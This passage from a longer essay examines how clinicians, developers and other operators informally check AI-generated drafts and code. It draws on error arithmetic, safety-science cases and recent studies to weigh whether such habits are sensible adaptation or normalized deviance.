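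On average, the regular users said they checked 70% of the AI's drafts line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check a smaller share of its drafts, though the correlation was moderate (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Users who had come across a relevant error checked 74% of drafts, compared with 64% for those who hadn't.

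The survey collected all its answers at once, so it can't establish that finding errors leads people to check drafts or that trusting the tool leads them to stop. People who read more drafts also have more chances to find an error. The 70% figure comes from users' own estimates, and fewer than half of the invited staff replied.

Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, which also divides our two managers. The survey can't distinguish well-aimed selective checking from complacency.

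Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 contain one serious error each. Staff read 700 of the drafts and catch 80% of the errors in those.

If the 50 errors are spread evenly across all the drafts, 35 of them are in the 700 that staff read. Staff catch 28 of those, so 22 get through. But if staff choose well which drafts to read, and those drafts contain 95% of the errors, they catch 38 and about 12 get through. In general, the number that gets through is E × (1 − s × c), where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them in the drafts that people read, and c is the share of those that readers catch.

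| Invented case: 1,000 drafts with 50 errors | Errors that get through if readers catch 80% | Errors that get through if readers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read 700 drafts, errors spread evenly | 22 | 36 |
| Staff read 700 drafts, which contain 95% of the errors | 12 | 31 |
| Staff read all 1,000 drafts | 10 | 30 |

Selective checking is nearly as good as reading everything if staff choose the right drafts, which supports the manager's approval of our doctor's habit. It could even be better if reading all 1,000 drafts made staff hurry. If they then caught less than 76% of the errors instead of 80%, they would let more errors through than by carefully reading the right 700.

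The right-hand column shows what happens if readers catch only 40% of errors, roughly the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects. Most errors then get through, however well people choose which drafts to read. A hospital in that position would gain more from improving how staff read drafts than from focusing on how many they skip.

The two explanations for the 70% imply different numbers of errors in the 300 unread drafts: about 15 if errors are spread evenly, but two or three if staff choose well which drafts to read. Nobody in Timișoara knows which number is closer, because finding out would require reading the drafts that staff chose to skip.

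How people choose which outputs to check gives some indication of how well their checks work. Our doctor chooses by how complicated the visit was, which the doctor knows without looking at the draft. Many people choose by the output instead. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants looked into the agent's work only if something in its answer seemed unlikely. This directs attention to errors that were already fairly easy to see, while answers that are wrong but plausible go unchecked.

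### How rules of thumb take hold

People seldom design their informal checks deliberately. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers had come to rely on four rules of thumb for reviewing finished work.

Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. Developers working with unfamiliar technology tended to trust the agent because they had little basis for judging it. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

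Each of these habits began as a response to a real difficulty. Developers read other people's code more slowly than their own, and when an agent writes the code, none of it is their own. Whenever the agent fixes one thing, they have to reread the rest in case it has changed something else. They also have far more to read. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner who said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

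Dhanorkar and colleagues disagreed much as our two managers did. One researcher initially saw the rules of thumb as risky shortcuts, while another saw them as ways of coping. They settled the dispute by going back to the interviews to see why developers had adopted the habits, and concluded that these were "necessary adaptations". That seems right about the developers' motives. But people can have good reasons for adopting a check that doesn't work, and the interviews didn't measure how many errors these habits caught.

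The second habit, taking passed tests as proof, depends on the tests capturing everything the product is supposed to do. One of the developers argued, reasonably, that if people could guarantee this, nobody would need to read the code. But the guarantee is hard to get, especially if an AI model also writes the tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even after the researchers had corrected the tests and supplied both a description of what the code should do and inputs that triggered the faults.

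A model that writes a test from faulty code may mistake the fault for the intended behavior. If the billing code ignores refunds, the model may write a test that expects refunds to be ignored, and the code will pass. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from faulty code, 3.8% of the tests confirmed the fault, 3.0% exposed it, and the rest did neither.

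In the Reddit posts that Atiku and colleagues analysed, clinicians described their own routines for working with AI scribes. One reread whole notes to correct "he" and "she" because the scribe often confused male and female patients. Another looked for missing details and dates. Several routinely shortened the history of the patient's illness, and one of them preferred deleting extra detail to missing something important. Another clinician used the scribe only for that history and completed the other sections without it.

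The last of these reduces the amount that needs checking, which is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool. Most of the others respond to errors the clinician has already seen. A clinician who has corrected many wrong pronouns will be good at finding more, but that gives little protection against kinds of error they have not noticed yet. One contributor reported never having seen or heard of an invented detail in their system. The scribe may have been that accurate, or the invented details may have been plausible enough to go unnoticed.

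Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking a draft against the source record, instead of reading it for plausibility, to catch omissions as well. This takes longer, and the reviewer needs access to the record. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight asymmetry" for cases where someone has to verify AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. The paper's direct evidence on checking AI-written documents comes from only four online discussions, but the definition fits the developer who reviewed code in a language they barely knew.

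### Checks that fail together

One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two different agents when working on something unfamiliar, and felt safer if their answers agreed. Whether that agreement should reassure anyone depends on whether the agents are independent, meaning that they don't fail for the same reasons.

A second check can be as accurate as the first and still add little if it misses many of the same errors. In an invented example, 50 drafts each contain one error, and two checks each miss 20% of errors. If the checks are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the errors, so two get through. If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first one misses, it catches nothing more and ten get through. Most pairs of checks fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both miss 4% + 0.5 × 20% × 80% = 12%, so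 six errors get through.

Asking a model to check its own work is the most obvious way to lose independence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six AI models questions about medical images. They then asked each model, without the earlier conversation, whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

To test whether the models were too lenient with all answers, not just their own, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much either, since it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time.

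Checking the solution to an equation is easier than finding it, because you can substitute the number and see whether the two sides match. But checking an answer about a scan usually means looking for the same feature in the same image, and a model that misread the image once is likely to misread it again. A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then had a fresh session report on that detail without seeing either answer. This lowered the rate at which models accepted wrong answers by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method based on solving the problem again. The programmers who tested a charge with an equal refund had similarly chosen a test whose result would differ if the code was wrong.

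All six models were small and much weaker than the leading systems, and self-checking doesn't always fail so badly. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old software and then judged whether their new version still behaved like the original. The new version behaved differently in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of these (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. The model that made the most errors was among those that caught all of their own, so an operator can't tell from a model's accuracy how well it will check its own work.

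A model from another company usually gives a better second opinion than one from the same company, but the improvement is often smaller than people hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, so as models improve, a second model may be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

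Forecasting provides a rough measure of how little a second or third model's opinion can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging them is equivalent to averaging 3/(1 + 2r) independent forecasters. That is about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 2.1 for humans at 0.2. Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model.

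Legal questions have definite answers, so they avoid that complication. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote missed some of these answers because too many models shared the same misconception.

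A second model is still useful, because if two agents disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer knows where to look. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the output is correct, although agreement is what reassured the developer.

A check depends on the checker's source material as well as on the checker. If our clinic's scribe misheard the name of a drug, a second model that checks the note against the same transcript will miss the error, whichever company built it. The words the doctor jotted down during the visit are an independent check because a transcription error can't affect them. But they cover only part of the note, and the doctor has to consult them before the draft influences their memory of the visit. A full read-through in the evening covers the whole note, but if the doctor has forgotten the visit by then, it can only test whether the draft is internally consistent.

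### A platform built by agents

Ferris and Bonilla describe someone who faced all of these problems at once. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she used coding agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice, including scheduling, payroll and note-taking support. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically oversee it by reading it line by line. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

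Before a change went live, she tried the page or feature in a private copy of the system. This worked well for anything visible on a screen. But she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, so for those she relied on automated monitors and on other agents that reviewed the code.

Several of these checks themselves failed silently. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so the rate excluded any check that never ran. (Our clinic would make the same mistake if it calculated its error rate only from reviewed notes.) In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

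The reviewing agents started without access to the conversation in which the code was written, but they came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it. Ferris and Bonilla accept that the reviewers may therefore have missed the same kinds of error. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies, none of which saw the others' answers. This check was more independent, though the forecasting and legal results suggest it was less independent than it looked.

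Her best defense was to check that her tests could detect the faults they were written for. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had the original failure recreated and confirmed that the test then failed, because a test that still passes with the fault present is worthless. The researchers later compared her checks with four published sets of security standards and rules, which nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it measures which topics the checks addressed, not whether they would catch a real attack. It is also a single case, and nobody knows how many defects she would have had with a different approach.

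Our doctor could recreate failures without software by asking a colleague to plant a few errors, such as a false allergy, a changed dose and a missing symptom, in practice drafts for made-up consultations. The doctor would then review the drafts in the usual way. Comparing them with the jotted words would probably catch the changed dose if the doctor had written the dose down. If the doctor never jots down allergies, the false one would get through every time, and the doctor would find that out in an afternoon without putting a patient at risk.

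## Criteria for telling the two apart

If our doctor tries the exercise with planted errors, the clinic will learn which mistakes get past the comparison with the jotted words, but its managers may still disagree about whether the habit is a sensible adaptation or normalized deviance. Safety researchers have proposed some criteria for separating the two, and other criteria follow from their work, though the researchers don't present those as tests. A good way to check a criterion is to find a clear case that it gets wrong.

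### Whether anyone broke a rule

Many organizations judge a practice by whether it complies with procedure. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) describes the underlying belief that a procedure is the best-thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job, so safety comes from following it.

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a book chapter by the psychologist Reason, distinguishes twelve kinds of rule-related behavior, a subject he had covered in a 1998 article with Parker and Lawton. A task may have a good rule, a bad rule or no rule, and an action is correct if it rests on an accurate view of the danger. Following a good rule or breaking a bad one is correct, and doing the opposite is incorrect. The finer divisions depend on whether the behavior suited the person's own goals, such as saving effort, and whether the person meant to cause damage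 or disruption.

On 6 July 1988, an explosion struck the oil and gas platform Piper Alpha. Emergency procedures required workers to gather in the galley, high up in the accommodation block. The galley lay in the path of a fireball that erupted over an hour later, and most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Compliance can also be dangerous outside emergencies, since Vaughan found that NASA's engineers had mostly followed their rules.

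Reason's classification shows why compliance fails as a criterion, but it's hard to apply in advance. Whoever applies it must already know whether the rule is a good one, which is what our two managers disagree about. Reason admits that in war the outcome of the battle usually determines whether a violation was correct. Where there is no rule, the classification separates correct from mistaken improvisation by whether the result was acceptable. Much checking of AI output is improvisation in this sense, because employers often require a review without saying how to do it, so the classification can only separate good checks from bad ones by their results.

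### Whether harm followed

Outcomes are a weak criterion, partly because a clean record over a few hundred notes rules out little. They are also poor evidence of whether a particular decision was sound.

British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some shackles were too short to connect except at the moment of impact, when the buffers were compressed, so shunters stayed between the wagons to couple them. Reason writes that an unacceptable number of shunters died each year. A shunter who did this a thousand times without injury still took the same kind of risk each time.

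A bad outcome can be just as hard to interpret. In 1998, the crew of a passenger jet near Halifax, Nova Scotia, noticed smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker uses the case to illustrate a double bind in which people are blamed for inflexibility if they stick to a procedure that no longer fits, and for deviating if they adapt and fail. The crash doesn't show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked, because the crew didn't know how much time they had.

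Dekker also notes that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding them before an accident doesn't show that they caused it.

### Whether the motive was safety or convenience

Ankersø and Nielsen propose using motive to distinguish adaptive resilience from normalized deviance, although only a minority of the pilots they surveyed who deviated did so mainly for safety. The criterion is appealing because it separates someone trying to protect a patient from someone trying to go home early.

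But people with good motives can make disastrous decisions. Before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the reactor's operators disconnected several safety systems so that engineers could repeat a test. Reason points out that the device they were testing was a safety measure, meant to keep the emergency cooling pumps running during a power failure until the diesel generators started.

Psych Safety's *Resilience and Precarious Success* summarizes fieldwork by Patterson and Wears in a children's cancer pharmacy. With minimal staffing and rising demand, an expert pharmacist mixed stable drugs a day ahead and left the door ajar to overhear which patients were getting worse. None of these adaptations had failed, but Patterson and Wears thought the system was using up its safety margin. Neither the pharmacist's motives nor the results showed this.

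Actions taken for convenience can also improve safety. A programmer who is bored with checking an agent's date calculations by hand might write a test that checks them automatically. Reason's classification allows for such cases because it separates whether an action suits the person from whether it is correct.

Besides motive, Slater and colleagues would ask whether the decision was reasonable given the circumstances, the state of the system and the information available. This is a fair way to judge blame, but it is less useful for judging whether a practice is safe. If our doctor has never noticed an invented detail in a note, it is reasonable to expect few of them, but that may be wrong because the scribe's errors can go unnoticed.

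### Whether the practice adds or removes an independent barrier

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that a workaround can create a hazard when it bypasses an intentional barrier. With AI tools, a manager also has to consider whether the barrier is independent of the tool, since it adds little if both fail for the same reasons. The hospital secretary who phoned physicians about unusual treatment plans added an independent barrier, whereas the nursing-home staff who split up excessive doses removed one.

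The doctor's comparison can add protection against a changed dose, but it replaces the full reading, which might have caught an invented allergy. The manager therefore has to apply the criterion to each kind of error separately.

Removing a barrier does little harm if it was catching almost nothing. A dermatologist interviewed in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) turned off an AI tool because it circled too many tiny changes in patients' skin, and compared the photographs by eye instead. That may have improved the examination. An added barrier can also weaken an existing one, as when nurses stopped checking drugs by eye because they expected the scanner to catch mistakes. The criterion works if managers consider what each barrier catches, rather than just counting barriers.

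### Whether its users could find out that it is failing

This criterion follows from Leveson's argument that people can catch problems only if they get a sign of them in time to act. A programmer who skips reading an agent's code for a web page will see at once if the page doesn't load. If the code miscalculates a tax once a year, the programmer may not find out for months.

Feedback isn't enough, since NASA's engineers measured the seal damage after each flight and still came to accept it. The criterion is also too strict for practices that only add protection. If the secretary's phone calls rarely caught anything, people might not notice, but the patients would be no worse off. Failing this test is serious for a practice that removes protection, because any later reassurance will be based on the absence of reported problems.

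### Whether those responsible for the system know of it

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory and critics of Safety-II both warn that a workaround nobody mentions leaves the underlying problem in place. This is a good reason for operators to disclose workarounds, but disclosure is a poor way to tell adaptive resilience from normalized deviance.

Reason describes a survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where workers kept unofficial written instructions known as "black books". Of those surveyed, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used such informal procedures. Many managers therefore knew about the practice, but they did not necessarily know whether the instructions were safe. NASA's senior officials also knew about the seal erosion but misjudged it.

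Conversely, a practice can be safe even if no manager has heard of it, but it is fragile. The pipe engineers' false temperatures, for example, worked only as long as the software stayed the same. A better test is therefore whether the people who can change the tool, the staffing or the rule know what the practice depends on and how it could fail.

### Whether it stays within the conditions that prompted it

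James Reason calls a violation "necessary" when people can't otherwise get the job done. Once they try it, they often find it easier than the official method, and it becomes a habit. A nurse who skips a scan because the scanner is broken may keep skipping scans after the repair.

A practice can also spread to other people. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) asked 750 Americans to select the brightest square in a row. Squares farther to the right paid more, so participants could earn more by breaking this rule slightly or completely. They chose once, saw what an earlier participant had done, and chose again. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (complete rule-breaking), seeing someone comply reduced rule-breaking by about 0.01, while seeing a major violation increased it by about 0.15. After seeing a minor violation, many participants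 copied it and a minority went further.

Molleman and colleagues then simulated how such responses could affect a group. A simulated person whose rule-breaking is at level r sees someone at level X and moves to (1 − s)r + sX, where s is the strength of the influence. If s is always between 0 and 1, people never move past the level they see, so rule-breaking levels off. If s is sometimes above 1, people can end up breaking rules more than the person they saw. For example, someone at 0 who sees a violation of 0.33 and responds with s = 1.5 moves to about 0.5. Even rare responses of this kind could take the group from widespread compliance to widespread rule-breaking.

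The experiment's rule was arbitrary and breaking it hurt nobody, so people may respond differently to a rule that protects patients. Still, the overshooting is worth watching for. The doctor in our example compares routine drafts with words jotted down earlier, but a colleague who sees the doctor sign them quickly might start signing drafts without comparing them with anything.

Staying within limits isn't always desirable. If the secretary's checklist works, other departments should probably copy it. Some conditions, such as the doctor's thirty-patient day, never end, so a workaround confined to them can still be permanent. The criterion is most useful for a practice that removes protection during a temporary problem.

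### Who bears the risk

Staff sometimes hide infusion pumps so that their next patient will have one. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that this worsens the shortage in the long run. The person who hides a pump sees the benefit, while the harm falls on patients elsewhere. This suggests that a workaround is suspect when its users don't bear the risk.

This criterion sorts practices wrongly in both directions, though. The shunters bore the risk themselves, but standing between the wagons was still unsafe. In medicine, patients bear most of the risk whether or not staff follow the procedure. The criterion is more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand. A programmer who tries out an agent on a private prototype needs little evidence that skipping a review is safe. The same programmer needs much more before skipping it for a payroll system, because the people whose wages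 depend on the code have no say in the decision.

### Whether it changes with safety evidence or production pressure

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for companies that develop AI. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, perhaps a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. They also expect normalization to make policy wording more permissive over time, and learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which safeguards apply. They say the test only partly distinguishes the two.

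We can adapt it to operators by looking at changes in their habits instead of changes in policy. Our doctor, for example, went from fully reading twelve drafts an evening to five. If the number fell in the week the doctor took over a colleague's patients, and stayed at five after the colleague returned, production pressure probably explains the drop. If it fell after an audit found few errors in routine notes, and rose again for a while whenever the vendor updated the scribe, the doctor was probably responding to evidence.

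NASA is a difficult counterexample, because its engineers relaxed their standard after studying new data on the seals, which looks like learning. But an observer should have been worried that the engineers kept concluding from the data that it was safe to fly. The test therefore also needs to cover whether bad news ever makes the practice stricter.

A move toward fewer checks is weak evidence of normalized deviance by itself, because an organization that learns a check is useless should drop it. Responses to pressure aren't always unsafe either. An emergency department has good reason to change how it works when ambulances arrive in bunches, and it would be more worrying if the department never changed back once the rush ended.

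This test concerns how people came to accept a practice, while the tests about barriers and feedback help a manager judge whether it is safe. A practice can fail those tests without being normalized deviance. For example, the nursing-home staff who split up doses may have had a bad idea from the start.

### Three hard cases

The criteria are most useful in cases where sensible people could disagree. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who would enter an age of 70 for a vigorous 80-year-old to see how the AI's output changed. Many of the clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed made their own decision about a patient's skin before consulting the AI. As a third case, suppose caseworkers in a housing office use an AI tool to draft letters to tenants and have stopped reading the low-stakes ones, such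 as acknowledgements.

The table treats the altered age as two practices, because comparing the results is very different from acting on the false one.

| Criterion | Enter 70 as well as 80 and compare | Treat the patient on the advice for age 70 | Decide first, then consult the AI | Stop reading low-stakes letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barrier | Removes nothing | Takes the true age out of the tool's calculation | Adds one, if disagreement can change the decision | Removes what may be the only check |
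| Could users see it failing? | Partly, since they have both answers | Rarely, since 70 is an ordinary entry | Yes, if they record their first decision and follow patients up | Only if someone reads a sample |
| Do those responsible know? | Matters little | Only if the record shows both ages | Easy to tell them | They may know only that letters go out on time |
| Does it stay within its conditions? | Yes, if it remains a trial | Not if it becomes routine for fit patients | Yes, unless the first look becomes careless | Not if the low-stakes category keeps growing |
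| Evidence or pressure? | Evidence, if odd answers reduce reliance on the tool | Neither, if nobody compares advice with results | Evidence, if clinicians review disagreements | Pressure, if the category grows when work piles up |
| Who bears the risk? | Nobody directly | The patient | The patient | The tenant |

Mingels and colleagues reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Clinicians who lacked formal training in a tool learned how it behaved by trying different inputs for both invented and real patients. The participants were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most clinicians, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

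Changing the patient's age entered in the tool is sensible as an experiment. If the tool recommends the same treatment at 70 and at 80, its advice doesn't depend much on age in this range. If the advice changes, it depends heavily on age, and the clinician can consider whether age is a good measure of this patient's health.

Acting on the advice for a 70-year-old is riskier, and Mingels and colleagues don't report that anyone did so. It resembles the pipe engineers' trick, but the engineers knew the right answer, whereas the clinician doesn't know whether a vigorous 80-year-old will respond to treatment like an average 70-year-old. Lowering the age could also count the patient's vigor twice. If doctors used to give the treatment only to unusually fit 80-year-olds, the tool's prediction for that age may already reflect their fitness.

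The clinician argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, and that clinicians should be able to make this judgment. That is a good reason to overrule the tool openly, by entering the true age and recording why the treatment departs from the advice. A colleague reading the record later can then see what the clinician did.

### Deciding before consulting the AI

Partridge and colleagues interviewed 30 dermatologists, family doctors and melanographers (skin-imaging technicians), 25 of whom had some experience with AI tools. Several didn't want the AI to influence their first impression. One family doctor examined every patient with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, before running any AI analysis. Experienced melanographers worried that newer colleagues used the AI as a guide and might not develop their own judgment.

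Clinicians who decide before consulting the AI keep the two opinions separate, but this prevents errors only if the AI's opinion can change their decision. Many clinicians said they mainly used the AI to confirm what they had already decided.

In an invented example, a clinician examines 100 melanomas and misses 20. The AI also misses 20%, independently of the clinician, so it flags 16 of the clinician's 20 misses. If the clinician reviews those 16 and changes half the decisions, the number missed falls to 12, but it stays at 20 if the clinician changes none. In four of the 20 misses, the AI also calls the melanoma harmless, which leaves the clinician more confident in a mistake.

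It also matters which AI result the clinician overrides. One dermatologist would remove a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI classified it as benign, which at worst means an unnecessary operation. Ignoring the AI when it flags a lesion that looks harmless could mean missing a cancer. Partridge and colleagues doubt whether experienced clinicians who use AI mainly for reassurance are really collaborating with it, and warn that these clinicians may not benefit from an accurate tool.

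Clinicians could make this practice much easier to judge by writing down their decision before they see the AI's. They could then count the disagreements and use biopsies to find out which was right. They would learn less about lesions that both classified as harmless, since most of those are never biopsied.

### Letters that nobody reads

How to judge the housing caseworkers' decision depends on what they mean by "low-stakes". If they chose the category by type of letter, before the AI wrote anything, they at least know which types they are skipping. If they skip whichever letters look routine, a mistake that makes an important letter look routine will also stop anyone from reading it.

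A letter that is low-stakes for the office can also be high-stakes for the tenant. An acknowledgement with the wrong reply date could make someone miss the chance to appeal. Tenants will probably complain if the AI gets their name wrong, but they can't complain that the letter omits their right to appeal if they don't know they have one.

The caseworkers could restore some feedback by reading a random sample of the letters. Suppose they send 400 a week and 2% contain a serious error. If they read 20, they have about a 33% chance of finding at least one error that week (1 − 0.98^20). After eight weeks and 160 letters, the chance is about 96%, provided readers recognize the errors and the errors occur independently. Sampling would keep the office from assuming the letters are accurate just because no one has reported an error, but it wouldn't protect the tenants whose letters nobody read.

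The category itself also needs watching, because it can grow gradually. If it started with acknowledgements, then took in appointment letters during a staff shortage and later refusals, each addition might have seemed small. Dekker describes how a departure from the original rule, once it succeeds, can become the norm against which people judge the next one.

### A label for a history

Vaughan's definition requires repeated signs of danger, so nobody can normalize deviance in a single evening. "Normalized deviance" therefore describes a practice over time.

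Unlike normalized deviance, adaptation can be a single act. The Piper Alpha divers did not routinely ignore evacuation procedures, but they were right to do so that time. A habit, however, has to remain adaptive as the tool, the cases and the operator change. A workaround can therefore begin as adaptation and become normalized deviance even if the operator does the same thing every day.

Suppose that in May our doctor finds an allergy the AI scribe invented, and responds to the warning by jotting down allergies during visits. In September the doctor finds an invented symptom, thinks "it does that sometimes", deletes it and changes nothing. By December the whole clinic regards invented details as a quirk of the scribe. The doctor has checked notes in much the same way since May, but warnings no longer have any effect. That is a better marker of the shift from adaptive resilience to normalized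 deviance than the day the doctor first skipped a full reading.

One objection is that this makes the label depend on the period chosen. A manager who saw adaptation when looking only at May would see normalization when looking at the whole year. This seems acceptable, since the practice changed during the year. It could change back if an audit in January persuaded the staff to take invented details seriously again.

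Managers can apply the criteria about barriers and feedback to a practice on its first day, so they can judge what an operator is doing now without waiting for a history to develop. Once the practice has a history, it gives them a better idea of where the practice is heading.

### When the criteria conflict

An informal check can add a useful barrier even if managers don't know about it. The barrier should count for more than whether managers know, because secrecy makes the check fragile but not harmful. When a practice removes protection, feedback should also count for more than whether managers know about it. If our clinic's manager approved skimming in writing but nobody ever compared a signed note with a recording, the approval wouldn't make skimming any safer.

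When good evidence supports removing a barrier, the decision should still depend on who bears the risk and what error rates the evidence can rule out. If an audit of 300 items found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A housing office might accept that for acknowledgement letters, but a hospital shouldn't accept it for chemotherapy doses.

In an emergency, an accurate view of immediate danger should outweigh all the other criteria. The divers on Piper Alpha couldn't have informed a manager or tested their plan. This exception is narrow because it applies only when there is no time to find out more. Our doctor's busy day happens every week, so the clinic has had plenty of time to do that.

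A practice may also arise from production pressure and still do no harm, as when staff drop a useless check only because they are short of time. Whether it is acceptable now should depend on the barrier and feedback criteria. Its origin is a reason to examine it again soon, since the same pressure may lead staff to drop a check that works.

In the doctor's case, the lack of feedback should count most, because neither the doctor nor either manager would currently find out if the workaround were failing. Comparing the notes with the jotted words is an independent check, and the doctor may well be choosing the right notes to read in full. But skimming the others removes some protection, and the patients bear the risk.

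## Whether to formalize, tolerate or suppress informal practices

Suppose our clinic's manager accepts that nobody would currently notice if the doctor's way of checking routine notes were failing. The manager still has to decide what to do about the doctor's method. Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, drew four possible responses from earlier research. An organization can prevent a workaround, redesign the work so that people don't need it, adopt it as the official procedure, or leave it alone.

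The researchers tested this scheme on a ward of about thirty beds in a Dutch hospital. One researcher spent 22 hours interviewing and watching staff and found twelve workarounds, most of them in the use of electronic records. The ward's team leader read a short summary of each and chose a response. The leader usually wanted to prevent the workaround, redesign the process or do both, and chose to adopt none, although one was an extra check that physicians made when they printed patients' home medication. The study ended before anyone could see whether the ward carried out these intentions.

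Beerepoot and van de Weerd expect adoption to take managers less effort than prevention or redesign, because staff already work that way. The leader may still have avoided adoption because a manager who makes a workaround official also becomes responsible for it.

### Suppressing a workaround

The case for suppression is that people most want to break a rule when they are least able to judge whether breaking it is safe. Forbidding exceptions makes most sense when someone has tested the safeguard, its failure could do serious harm, and the operator would get no warning. Scanning a high-risk drug before giving it nearly meets all three conditions.

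Suppression also suits tools that an organization has had no chance to vet. NHS England took this approach to AI scribes that fell short of its standards. Doctors could still use products that met the standards, so they could comply without going back to typing.

When suppression fails, it is usually because people carry on and hide it. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) studied how nurses in two Australian hospitals felt about working around the software for giving medication. The researchers observed 91 shifts or parts of shifts, interviewed 46 people and ran seven focus groups. The software wasn't AI, and the fieldwork appears to date from around 2010, but the nurses were in much the same position as our doctor. They accepted the reason for the rule but had too little time to follow it every time.

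Many nurses lowered their voices when they discussed workarounds and called them "dodgy" or "naughty". One nurse said in a private interview that she never used them, although the researchers had seen her do so. She then agreed in a group discussion with senior staff that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Some nurses gave a drug early but signed for it at the scheduled time, so the electronic record showed the dose as on time. Staff who supported the software said they could see the record but had to infer what had happened on the ward.

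A ban can therefore damage the information managers need to judge whether it works. Suppose our clinic sets its software to block a signature until the doctor has scrolled to the end of the draft. Within a week, every note will show a complete scroll, but some doctors will scroll without reading. The manager will then have worse evidence than before, because the log will look like proof that doctors read every draft.

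Suppression seemed to work on some wards. Nurses named units where nobody accepted workarounds with the medication software, and some admired those units. Others pointed out that nurses on one such ward often worked through their breaks and stayed late. If our clinic wants doctors to read every draft in full, it will have to give them time to do it, or they will have to use their own.

### Tolerating a workaround

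Tolerating workarounds takes little effort and leaves room for judgment in cases that a rule can't settle in advance. Debono and colleagues often saw nurses leave the mobile computer outside the room of an infectious patient. Taking it in could spread dangerous bacteria, but leaving it out meant giving drugs without the record at the bedside. To reduce the second risk, some nurses had a colleague read the record aloud from the doorway. A rule always requiring the computer at the bedside would have been simpler, but not obviously safer.

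An organization also can't fix everything at once. Nurses on the Dutch ward often wrote patients' measurements on paper and typed them up later in a quiet spot, because other patients interrupted them with questions at the bedside. Beerepoot and van de Weerd suggest that a manager might reasonably accept this workaround if staff prefer it, it causes no serious problem and the alternative is expensive.

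The danger is that nobody takes responsibility for the risk. At one of the Australian hospitals, policy allowed only permanent staff to hold a ward's keys. Nurses said that managers ignored this rule and put temporary nurses in charge when they needed to. This kept the ward working, but one temporary nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong.

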